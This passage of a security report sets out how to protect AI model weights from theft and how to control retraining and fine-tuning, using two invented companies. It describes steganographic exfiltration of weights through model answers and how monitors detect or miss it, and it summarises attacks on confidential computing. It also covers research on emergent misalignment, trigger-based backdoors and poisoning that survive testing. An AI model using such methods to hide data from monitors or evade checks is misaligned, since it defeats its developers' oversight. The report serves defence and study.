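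A thief can shorten that time by compressing the weights first. Developers often store weights in 4 bits instead of 16 to make a model cheaper to run. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, pointed out that a thief can compress the weights much further than a developer can, because the thief doesn't need the compressed model to run quickly and can repair the damage later by further training.

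Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained the damaged model on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the original training data. Its accuracy on a standard test of knowledge was then only 1.6 per cent lower than the original's. A model with random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the ability must have come from the compressed weights. Brown and colleagues describe the compression as 16-fold, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

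| Form of the weights | Size | Time at 10 Gbit/s | Time at 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes per weight | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 23 days |
| 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 6 days |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 144 GB | 2 minutes | 40 hours |

The last row assumes that a trillion-weight model would survive this treatment as well as a small one, which nobody has shown. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better. They suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold, but they measured only how closely that model's compressed weights matched the originals and did not test whether it would work after repair. A company setting a limit should still assume that a thief would need to move less data than the full file contains.

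Shorter thefts are also less likely to be noticed. If the company has a chance *p* of detecting the thief on any given day, the thief gets through *T* days undetected with probability

(1 − *p*)^*T*

With a 5 per cent daily chance of detection, a theft lasting 23 days would succeed about 30 per cent of the time. If compressing the weights cut the theft to 40 hours, it would succeed about 92 per cent of the time. Real detection would also depend on how the thief behaved.

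The limit on outgoing data has to apply to the whole protected network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server could send 1 megabyte per second, the attacker would have all two terabytes of weights in 200 seconds.

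To set a limit on outbound data, a company first has to find out what normally leaves its network, such as logs, backups and software packages. Anthropic found that this work also improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. In 2025 it described its limits as preliminary, and expected them to become low enough over time to make an undetected theft very difficult. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, so that an attacker who controls the software can't raise it.

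Egress limits don't protect the weld model, because its 100 megabytes could be copied out in 100 seconds even at the slower rate. Adapters are also small, and *Kraken* (2026) points out that if a company has only added an adapter to a public model, a thief needs just the adapter. Small files need to be kept on machines with no outside connection or behind strict access rules.

### Hiding the weights in the model's answers

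The language-model company can't set its limit at 1 megabyte per second if customers need more. Suppose its servers produce a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each. The service then legitimately sends out about 4 megabytes of text per second, a rate at which the full two terabytes could leave in about six days. A cap on volume would not detect weights sent in place of that text, because the total would be normal.

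A simple filter would catch weights sent out as long strings of numbers, but an attacker who controlled a server could hide them in ordinary prose. Hiding a message inside something that looks innocent is called *steganography*. If "big" and "large" would both fit in a sentence, for example, the server could use "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice with a customer account would read the answers and put the bits back together.

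Hiding the stolen data in the model's answers slows the theft, and the accomplice also has to receive the answers that contain it. If the accomplice's accounts received a tenth of all the text, and a tenth of that text could carry hidden data, the data would leave at 40 kilobytes per second. At that rate, stealing the full file would take about 19 months, but stealing the version compressed to 1.15 bits per weight would take six weeks.

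Developers can screen a model's answers with a second language model that flags improbable text. Rinberg and colleagues consider this a first defence that needs few resources, but a capable attacker can choose words that keep the text natural.

### Checking that answers came from the model

A better check is for the company to recalculate what the model should have written. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one using random numbers. Computers generate those numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, so a second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same token. A token chosen to carry stolen data will often differ from the one the second machine picks.

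Rinberg and colleagues propose a system that works as follows:

1. A gateway records every prompt, answer and seed in a log that the model server can't alter.
2. A separate, closely guarded verification server picks some of the records at random.
3. It runs the trusted model over each answer and works out which token the seed should have produced at every position.
4. It flags tokens that do not fit, and the security team investigates unusual patterns.

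Checking an answer is typically three to ten times as fast as generating it, because the verification server already has the whole answer and can process all the tokens together instead of one after another. Checking a tenth of the traffic might therefore add 1 to 3 per cent to the company's computing.

Even uncompromised servers do not match perfectly, because small rounding differences between two machines can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. An attacker can hide data among these mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues therefore calculated how much information an attacker could send using only tokens that the check would tolerate. They tested four models on 500 prompts each. For the largest, with 30 billion weights, hidden data was limited to less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the traffic, while the check raised false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of tokens.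 This would slow a theft more than 200-fold.

For the language-model company, a 200-fold slowdown would increase the time needed to steal the weights from six days to more than three years. This assumes the weights can't be compressed. If the thief could shrink them 14-fold, the theft would take about 12 weeks. But the factor of 200 comes from an upper limit on how much data an attacker could hide, and a real attacker would probably hide less, which would make the theft slower.

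The system also depends on a trustworthy verification server, accurate logs and a random selection that the attacker can't predict. It doesn't cover other ways of stealing the weights, such as carrying them out on a disk or hiding them in the timing of the model's answers.

### Deciding when to raise an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that Rinberg's team would class as dangerous. The rule raised a false alarm in at least 98 per cent of harmless runs of 250 responses. It also missed every attack by a server that did not know the seed, because the server used only tokens that the model ranked highly and the rule flagged only low-ranked ones.

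Their own method considers how close the choice was. Rounding can easily reverse a near-tie but seldom a clear win, so a mismatch where one token was well ahead is more suspicious. The team first measures how often such mismatches occur in trusted responses. The monitor then keeps a running score, starting at 1, and updates it after every response:

new score = old score × (1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*))

*A* is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it does not. The normal rate is *q*, estimated cautiously, and *λ* sets how strongly each response counts. If *q* is 2 per cent and *λ* is 10, a suspicious response multiplies the score by 10.8 and an ordinary one multiplies it by 0.8. On normal traffic the average factor is

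0.02 × 10.8 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 1

so the score has no tendency to rise. An attacker who causes more mismatches than normal makes it grow. The monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "well ahead", and raises an alarm at 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs, as long as the traffic resembles the trusted sample.

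This method caught every attack by a server that did not know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms in the tests. A server that knew the seed was harder to catch because it could restrict the hidden data to near-ties. The monitor always caught this server on a model with 32 billion weights when it hid 0.026 bits per token, but never caught it within 250 responses on a different model with 30 billion weights, even at 0.030 bits per token.

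Even a thief who received every answer would need about 17 years to extract the full two terabytes at 0.030 bits per token and a million tokens per second, or 14 months to extract the compressed version. The company may have replaced the model by then. But a 256-bit encryption key could leak in only about 8,400 tokens, so the server should erase the key as soon as it has loaded the weights.

### How confidential computing works

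*Confidential computing* is hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and can prove which software is handling it. It deals with the readable copy of the weights on each server, and matters most when the company rents machines from a cloud provider. In outline, it works like this:

1. The processor starts a sealed virtual machine, a computer within the computer, and encrypts its memory with a key that stays in the chip. Whoever runs the host computer sees only scrambled data.
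2. The processor calculates a hash of the software that it loads into the virtual machine.
3. It signs the hash with a secret key that only a genuine chip should have. This signed report is called *remote attestation*.
4. The accelerator produces a similar report about its own built-in software. The virtual machine checks that report before sending it any work.
5. The company's key-management system compares both reports with its approved list. If they match, it sends the key for the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
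6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and starts to serve the model.

Attestation is evidence that a genuine chip loaded a particular version of the software. It does not show that the software is free of flaws or that the weights are free of backdoors. An ordinary attestation report also does not show where the machine is or whether somebody has attached a device to it.

The protection is also uneven within a server. Confidential computing on an ordinary processor encrypts the system's main memory, but accelerators have their own memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), someone with physical access could recover readable weights from an accelerator's memory even with confidential computing switched on. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that outsiders have trouble assessing Nvidia's version because it is proprietary and complex.

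### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 showed

In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that cheap equipment could defeat the protection on current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and monitors the data passing through. The researchers built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

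The memory encryption gave the same result whenever the processor wrote the same data to the same place. The researchers used the repeated patterns to work out the secret key that an Intel processor uses for attestation. They could then sign false reports that let an unprotected machine pass as a secure one, and they showed that it could pass Nvidia's check as well. In the procedure above, the key-management system would release the key to the weights at step 5. The attack also requires control of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

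The other attack, Battering RAM, also uses a device next to the memory, but it misdirects the processor so that two addresses lead to the same place. It works on Intel and AMD servers, and KU Leuven (2025), which did the research, suggests that data-centre maintenance staff could carry it out without leaving a trace. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the same kind of memory encryption, which manufacturers can fix only by changing the hardware.

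Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope because they never promised protection from someone who can open the server. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), manufacturers chose to give up resistance to physical attacks to make confidential computing faster. A company with its own guarded data centre could reasonably accept that trade-off, but it would still have to trust its maintenance staff, even though confidential computing might seem to remove that need.

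Two attacks published in 2026 need no physical access, so guards and locked doors would not stop them. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious cloud host can use one of them, Fabricked, to read and change supposedly protected memory on AMD servers and to forge attestation reports. The researchers who developed it reported a 100 per cent success rate. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracts the root secret that an AMD server processor uses to derive its attestation key.

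Confidential computing is still worth using because it stops an administrator from simply reading a server's memory. But the company should not release a key to a machine just because it presents a valid attestation report. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only individual processors they know to be in secure places. The company could keep a list of these processors, install security updates promptly, and replace attestation keys after a serious flaw is discovered.

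For stronger protection, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a *secure weight module*, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the calculations internally. It would accept only a few fixed commands and have no general-purpose software for an attacker to exploit. The module is still a proposal, so neither invented company can plan around it yet.

### Detecting a theft

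Legitimate uses of the weights are fairly regular, which makes unusual ones easier to spot. Servers load the weights when they start, and approved jobs read them at known times. The company should set alerts for any other read, for requests from machines that aren't on the approved list, and for outbound traffic that can't be traced to a job. Alerts need to reach someone who can act on them even at night, because stealing the weights at full network speed takes less than half an hour.

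Decoys take little effort to set up and produce few false alarms. The company can create a file with the name and size of a valuable checkpoint and fill it with random numbers. No legitimate job needs to open it, so anyone who does either made a mistake or is looking for something to steal. Decoy passwords work the same way. RAND includes decoys at SL3, and Anthropic uses them too. An insider who knows where the real file is would not touch the decoy, so decoys are more useful against outsiders exploring the network.

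### Responding to a theft

The company should decide in advance who may cut off the service, since the decision could cost a great deal of revenue and leave little time for discussion. A sensible order of work is:

1. Stop outbound traffic from the affected machines, but keep them running if possible, so that investigators can examine their memory.
2. Disable the accounts and permissions that the intruder may have used.
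3. Replace the encryption keys and re-encrypt the remaining copies.
4. Use the egress logs to estimate how much left the network and which version of the model it came from.
5. Notify the authorities, hosting partners and any customers whose data may have left too.

Stopping a theft partway is still worthwhile, because part of a model is probably much less valuable than the whole. Replacing the encryption keys protects copies that the thief has not yet taken, even if the thief has an old key. A thief who already has both the old key and the encrypted file can still decrypt that file.

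None of these steps undoes a completed theft. The company can ask a court to order the return of the weights, but it has no way to find every copy. It can't install a security fix on a stolen model or close the account of someone who misuses it.

A hidden mark in the weights could at least help investigators trace where a stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues compared such *forensic watermarks* with making weights harder to compress and making them harder to find on the system. They preferred the watermark because it needed few resources and was reasonably robust. If each data centre held a differently marked copy, the company could tell which centre the thief had reached.

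### Known leaks, and copying through answers

Few leaks of model weights are publicly known. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time had irreversibly leaked. It cited reports that a language model from Meta appeared online in March 2023, and that the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. Theft may not be rare, though, since a careful thief would not publish the copy.

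Some well-known incidents involved something other than weights. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design, which is a theft of know-how. No one has reported that the group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 copied its weights.

A model can also be copied through its answers. In *distillation*, a developer asks a model many questions and trains another model to imitate the replies. Researchers have also used models' answers to recover the exact weights of very simple models and the exact final layer of a larger one. But Brown and colleagues note that imitations of language models usually perform much worse than the originals, while a thief with the weights gets the same model.

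Egress limits are almost useless against distillation. A million answers of 500 tokens come to about 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of the weights. Inference verification would not flag them either, because every answer is genuine. RAND's measures include a cap on the number of answers per account. The company can also look for groups of accounts that ask unusually systematic questions, though a patient imitator could spread the questions over many accounts and make them look like ordinary use.

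## Approving and recording changes made by retraining and fine-tuning

Both invented companies will keep changing their models after release. The weld contractor will want to add images from the latest inspections, and the language-model company adjusts its model every few weeks. An attacker could hide an alteration among these legitimate changes, and a well-meaning engineer could make the model worse without noticing. Each company therefore needs an exact record of what it has approved, and a rule for how much testing a change requires and who must sign it.

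### What the approved version consists of

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK nuclear regulator, recommends configuration control for every element that may affect how the final system behaves, including the training data, the test data and the training process. A company can use records of these to trace where the weights came from. But the answers users get also depend on several components outside the weights, and a company can change any of them without editing its own source code.

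| Configuration item | What it is | How a change alters behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned | Retraining replaces them |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights | A different adapter can change the model's skills, tone or refusals |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits that store each weight | Rounding shifts every weight slightly and can reverse a borderline answer |
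| Tokenizer | The table that turns text into numbered tokens | If two entries trade places, the model receives different words |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the company puts before each request | One added sentence can permit or forbid a whole topic |
| Retrieval data | Documents that the software looks up and adds to a request | A wrong document can produce a wrong answer |
| Serving code | The software that runs the model, with its libraries and settings | A library update or a higher randomness setting can change the answers |

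The weld model has no tokenizer, system prompt or retrieval data. Its closest equivalents are the steps that resize each X-ray image and adjust its contrast, and the score above which the software marks a weld.

Engineers can easily overlook a change in precision because they tend to think of it as a storage matter. If the contractor stores each weight in 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2. Most of these errors cancel out across 25 million weights, but a cracked weld that used to score 0.51 might now score 0.49, and with a threshold of 0.50 the software would no longer mark it.

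The company should give the whole combination a single version number, so that changing any item creates a new version even if the weights stay the same. Retrieval data may change every hour, which is too often to approve each change separately. The company can instead approve the rules for admitting documents, and save the documents and a hash of the collection at each change. An investigator can then work out which documents the model could have used on a given day.

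### Signing the approved version

A digital signature ties the approved files to whoever approved them. It relies on two related keys: a private key that the signer keeps secret, and a public key that anyone can use to check the result. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. It works as follows:

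1. The signing program calculates a hash of every file in the bundle, such as the weights, settings, tokenizer and data sets.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a *manifest*.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key, so one signature covers all the files.
4. It saves the signature in a separate file beside the model and leaves the model's own files untouched.
5. The recipient recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the public key.

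Changing one weight or swapping the tokenizer makes a signed model fail verification. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing format stores the manifest and the signature in one file. A company can sign with its own certificates, with plain keys, or through Sigstore, a signing service that ties each signature to a login. Sigstore leaves no long-lived key to steal, though anyone who takes over the login can sign.

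Like a hash, a valid signature shows only that a file is the approved one, not that the approved model is free of a backdoor. Old versions also keep their valid signatures, so an attacker who cannot forge a signature might reinstall last year's model, which has a known weakness, and the plant's computer would accept it. The plant therefore needs a list of the versions it currently approves, and its inspection software should check that list as well as the signature. It would also help if both the contractor and the plant signed each model. The contractor's signature would show where the model came from, and the plant's would show that it had accepted this version for use.

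The signing format does not yet have standard fields for a model's training data or hardware, although Maruseac and colleagues expect to add them. Until then, a developer can put the provenance record in the bundle as one more file, so that the signature covers it.

### Why a small adapter is not a small change

Engineers often judge a change by the size of the file, which is misleading for adapters. The common kind is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. A language model keeps its weights in large tables called matrices. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains

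4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights

LoRA leaves this matrix, *W*, alone and trains two thin ones: *B*, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A*, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The shared dimension, 16, is the *rank*. Together they add

2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights

or about 0.8 per cent of the original number. At two bytes each, they take up roughly 260 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph.

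The model then calculates with *W* + *B* × *A*, apart from a scaling factor. The product *B* × *A* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so it can shift all 16.8 million weights, although LoRA limits the patterns in which they can shift. Because the shifts suit one particular *W*, an adapter that passed its tests on one version of the language model needs new tests on the next version.

### What narrow fine-tuning has done to models

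In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer in the training data contained a security flaw that it did not mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers 20 per cent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, it suggested hiring a killer to a user who was tired of her husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned, the rate was about 50 per cent.

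In the control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. A reviewer who read only the answers in the two insecure data sets could not have told which one was dangerous.

The misaligned models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a company that checked only refusals would have approved them. In another experiment, fine-tuning produced a model that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so tests without the trigger would have missed the problem. Stopping the training early did not look like a remedy, because the misalignment began to grow while the model was still learning its coding task.

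The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the team selected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the rate was 6 per cent on a broader set of 48 questions chosen in advance. The paper also offers a partial explanation, based on a pattern of internal activity that was present before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern throughout training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen a tendency the model already has, which would explain why so few examples can have such a large effect.

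Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, looked at how much the effect varies. They fine-tuned eight publicly available models on 13 data sets each and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

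A model that deceived users in 60 per cent of tests before fine-tuning and 80 per cent afterwards would have a shift of 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5.

The average shift ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another, with no clear link to size. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly shifted, so the bad answers caused the shift, not fine-tuning itself. However, the team trained each combination only once and used other language models as judges. The most affected model had also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score. The least affected model has an unusual structure, and the adapters reached only part of it.

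A single score can fail to show that fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions when results were averaged over the eight models, but discriminatory answers became more common, with an average shift of 0.18. Models fine-tuned on one set of bad mathematics answers also scored zero on those questions, but deception shifted by 0.31. A company that retests a fine-tuned model should therefore measure several behaviours separately and compare each with the same behaviour before fine-tuning.

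Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training directly, so that a model complies with harmful requests it used to refuse. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which small amounts of data, even harmless data, were enough to cause this, and in which using an adapter also caused it.

Filtering the data may not prevent these effects. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining data could still make it misaligned. If a developer uses text or labels that a model produced, the provenance record should name that model and its version.

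All these experiments used language models. The weld model can only return a score, so it cannot give hostile advice. But training on one kind of weld could make it worse at another, and an average over all welds might not show the decline.

### Which changes need fresh approval

Adelard concludes that any change to the inputs of training probably requires complete revalidation of the model, because nobody can predict what the change will affect. Software teams usually retest only the parts that a change touches, but that would not be enough here. Approving a plan for changes in advance can avoid the wait for a new decision, but the model would still need to be fully retested after each change.

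An engineer can sort a proposed change with four questions:

1. Will the model have a new purpose, or work under new conditions? If so, the change needs fresh approval.
2. Will the weights, the adapter or the precision change? If not, partial retesting may be enough.
3. Does an approved plan cover this type of change, these data sources and these settings? If not, it needs fresh approval.
4. Did the new version pass every test in the plan? If not, it goes to a reviewer or back to the developer.

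| Change | May proceed under an approved plan | Partial retesting is enough | Needs fresh approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Same kind of data and same starting weights; all tests passed | Never | New data source, starting weights or type of weld |
| Fine-tuning | Named data sources and unchanged reward definition; all tests passed | Never | New reward definition or new ability |
| Adapter | Same purpose and same main model; all tests passed on the combination | Return to a combination that the company already tested | New purpose or new main model |
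| Compression | Method and precision named in the plan; all tests passed on the compressed version | New file format with every number unchanged | New method or fewer bits |
| Continuous learning | New data collected for a scheduled retraining | Never | Any change of weights during use |

Partial retesting is mostly suitable for changes to system prompts, retrieval data and serving code. If the company adds a sentence about refunds to the system prompt, it can rerun the tests about refunds and a fixed sample of the other tests, in case the sentence has side effects. The company should run the full set of tests when it changes instructions that restrict the model's behaviour.

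Continuous learning, in which a model updates its weights while in use, is hard to fit into any approval process because the owner would have to show that every change the model could make is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases. The language-model company can get much of the benefit by collecting user feedback for a few weeks, checking it and training a new version offline.

### Setting pass marks for a new version

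*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents hospital software that follows a set procedure for approving retrained models. After each retraining, the software tests the new model on a fixed set of patients and issues one of four decisions: approve, approve conditionally, send to clinical review, or reject. A separate alarm warns if the version already in use seems to be failing.

In one test, software for approving model changes checked versions of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version had a *sensitivity* of 0.723, meaning that it caught 72.3 per cent of the cases, and this became the permanent reference. The software was set to reject any version below 0.65. A later version, trained partly on another hospital's data, reached 0.702, but the software sent it to review because it was more than 0.015 below the reference.

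Comparing each version with a fixed reference prevents a slow decline. If each release were allowed to score one percentage point lower than the one before, ten releases could lose ten points without failing a test.

In the last round, the researchers deliberately corrupted 25,000 records. Sensitivity fell to 0.428, and the software rejected the model. But a common overall measure of accuracy, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, fell only from 0.922 to 0.912. The weld contractor should therefore test its model at the threshold the plant uses.

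The choice of pass marks also matters. In the previous round, the software approved a model whose false alarm rate had risen to 14.4 per cent, from 6.7 per cent in the first version, because the limit on false alarms was very loose. Afdideh and colleagues describe their limits as illustrative, and they constructed the later sepsis rounds to trigger particular decisions. The experiment shows that the rules work as written, but not how often they would catch a real problem.

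### The FDA's plans for changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already authorises some changes to medical AI before developers make them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends a plan with three parts:

- a description of the changes the developer intends to make;
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
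- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. The developer can then make the described changes without applying again. In earlier slides, the FDA also asked developers to define acceptance criteria beforehand. The law firm Ballard Spahr's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), adds that changes must stay within the device's intended use and that departing from the plan requires a new submission.

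One developer has used such a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and false alarms as the original. The developer kept the test set locked, made sure that no patient appeared in both the training and the test data, and compared the two versions on subgroups of patients. All of this would also apply to welds. For example, X-rays of the same weld should never be divided between the training and test data, because the model might recognise the weld instead of the crack.

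The plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the agency cleared or approved in 2024 had one, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. The European Union's AI Act allows for predetermined changes, but Afdideh and colleagues found no equivalent European procedure for approving a plan.

### Whether such plans suit systems of higher consequence

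Lamb reports in *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may draw on the FDA's experience in future work on its guides. A joint paper by the NRC and the Canadian and British nuclear regulators (CNSC and ONR) mentions a "pre-determined change control and notification process", but only when discussing systems whose failure would have little or no effect on safety.

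That limit seems right for now. A plan depends on the quality of its tests, and Adelard judges that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that safety systems normally need. The medical experience is also less reassuring than it might be. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reported incidents with medical AI, which found the reporting system inadequate because a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an incident. If some updates made devices slightly worse, the reports might never show it.

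The FDA's three parts concern changes that the developer intends, not deliberate tampering, and a backdoored model could pass every performance test in a plan. If attackers might target a system, its plan should therefore also require a complete provenance record and two signatures for each run.

There is still a good argument for using plans, because the developer and the regulator agree on the pass marks before anyone knows the result, so nobody can lower them to suit a model that took months to build. Plans can also avoid approval delays that leave a faulty model in use while a better one waits. For a system whose failure could cause severe harm, a sensible compromise is to agree on the methods and pass marks in advance but have an independent person approve each release.

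The weld model is a good candidate for a full plan because it has one narrow task and an inspector checks part of its work. The language-model company could write a plan for narrow changes, such as a monthly correction of factual errors, but it could not list every behaviour a broader update might affect.

### Fine-tuning services that customers share

Many developers sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, and the developer trains an adapter and serves it only to that customer. A customer can therefore produce a broadly misaligned version of a model on the developer's own machines without access to its weights, as Betley and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

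The language-model company has to keep customers from harming each other as well. An adapter can memorise parts of its training examples, so it deserves the same secrecy as the data. The company should:

- store each customer's data and adapters separately, under a different encryption key;
- run each training job without a network connection and clear the machine's memory afterwards;
- accept data from customers but no code, and let them choose settings only within fixed ranges;
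- tie every adapter to one customer account and one version of the main model.

Mistakes are most likely at the serving stage, because the same servers handle requests from many customers and use a different adapter for each. A mix-up could send one customer's confidential material to another. On every request, the server should check that the account owns the adapter and refuse the request if it doesn't. The server should not switch to the model without the adapter unless it tells the customer, who may rely on restrictions that the adapter contains. Servers often save intermediate results to speed up repeated requests, and they need to keep these separate for each customer too.

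Before serving an adapter, the company should run automatic tests for refusals, deception and other behaviours that the customer had no reason to change. These tests should cause little trouble for honest customers, since the benign data sets in Domingues's experiments produced almost no shift. A person should review any failed test, because a customer who builds a tool for security training may have a legitimate reason for unusual data. The customer has to decide whether the adapter works well enough for its purpose.

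The company should not train the main model on customers' data without a separate approval, because a poisoned upload would then affect every user instead of just one adapter. When the company replaces the main model, it has to retrain and retest the adapters, so customers need notice and a period when both versions are available.

### Recovering from tampering

Once a company confirms that somebody has tampered with a model, it should work in this order:

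1. Take the affected version out of use and remove it from the list of approved versions. The plant can have inspectors examine every weld image in the meantime.
2. Keep copies of the model and the logs for the investigation.
3. Use the provenance records to find when the bad input first entered training.
4. Find the last checkpoint from before that moment and verify its hash against a record that the attacker could not have changed.
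5. Go back to an earlier approved version, or retrain from the trusted checkpoint with clean inputs.
6. Run all the tests again and add new ones for the behaviour that the attacker planted.
7. Trace every adapter and later model that started from the affected weights, and treat them the same way.

Rolling back is quick, but the older version may lack important corrections. Retraining takes longer, and how much longer depends on which checkpoints the company kept. Suppose somebody altered the reward definition on day 50 of a 90-day run. If the company kept a checkpoint every 15 days, it can resume from day 45 and repeat the last 45 days of training. If it kept one only every 30 days, it has to resume from day 30 and repeat 60 days.

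Checkpoints help much less against poisoned documents scattered through the training data. If 250 documents are spread at random over a 90-day run, the first one appears on average after

90 ÷ 251 ≈ 0.36 days

or about nine hours. Almost every checkpoint has then trained on some poison. The one from day 30 would have seen about 83 of the documents. That is fewer than the 100 that failed to produce a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but the company could not rely on results from much smaller models. It might have to start again from the beginning, at a cost of months of computing.

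### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Further training on clean examples may not remove a backdoor from a tampered model, although it would be far cheaper than replacing the model. If the clean examples never contain the trigger, the hidden behaviour never appears, so training doesn't correct it as an error. It may still fade as the weights change for other reasons. Experiments on poisoned training data are consistent with this. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested weakened only slowly during clean training, and the one that Hu and colleagues planted survived clean fine-tuning.

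Domingues and colleagues report that some countermeasures to emergent misalignment hide the behaviour instead of removing it, so the models pass the standard evaluations but still misbehave in a particular context. A developer who knows which context triggers the misbehaviour can train the model to ignore it and confirm that the training worked, but the attacker may have planted another trigger.

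The language-model company could reasonably use further training as a stopgap while it prepares a clean replacement, provided that it also restricts what the model can do. It should not restore the model's approval on the strength of that training alone. The weld contractor does not need to take that risk, because it can retrain in an afternoon. But if the backdoor came from the public image model, retraining from the same starting weights could bring it back. The contractor would then have to choose a different starting model, which needs new approval.

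### Retraining the weld model, from request to release

Suppose the plant has finished a round of inspections, and the contractor wants to add 600 newly labelled images to improve detection of fine cracks. When the plant bought the model, it approved a change plan that covers new images of the same types of weld from the same X-ray equipment, with the same starting weights and settings.

An engineer at the contractor writes a run request with the purpose and the hashes of all the inputs. She confirms that the plan covers the change. A change that added images of a new metal would fall outside the plan and need a full review.

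To check the data, a second inspector examines a random sample of the new images without seeing the first inspector's labels. The two inspectors disagree about two images and settle both cases together. The contractor then hashes the final set.

An engineer from the plant signs the request after comparing it with the last approved run. The launch service checks the hashes and both signatures, then starts the training. The contractor repeats the run on a second computer with the same type of chip and gets matching weights.

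The locked test set has 500 cracked welds that the contractor never used for training. The reference version found 480 of them, and the new version found 486. But the plan also limits how many fewer cracked welds of each type the new version may find. For the 100 in thick-walled pipe, the plan allows two fewer, and the new version found four fewer (94 instead of 98), so it fails despite its better total.

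The limit could have been stricter, but a model can fail by chance when the group is small. A model that finds 98 per cent of such cracks in the long run would find fewer than 96 in a group of 100 about 5 per cent of the time.

The engineer sees that only 12 of the 600 new images show thick-walled pipe. She adds 80 more from the plant's archive and submits a second request, which goes through the same checks. This time the model finds 487 cracks, including 98 in thick-walled pipe, and its false alarms stay within the limit. The plan allows only two attempts on the same test set, because a developer who keeps trying will eventually pass by luck.

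The contractor bundles the weights with the image-preparation settings, the threshold, the software version and the provenance record, and signs the bundle's manifest. The plant verifies the bundle with the contractor's public key, which it receives by a separate route. It then runs a few known images to confirm that the scores match the contractor's, and adds its own signature.

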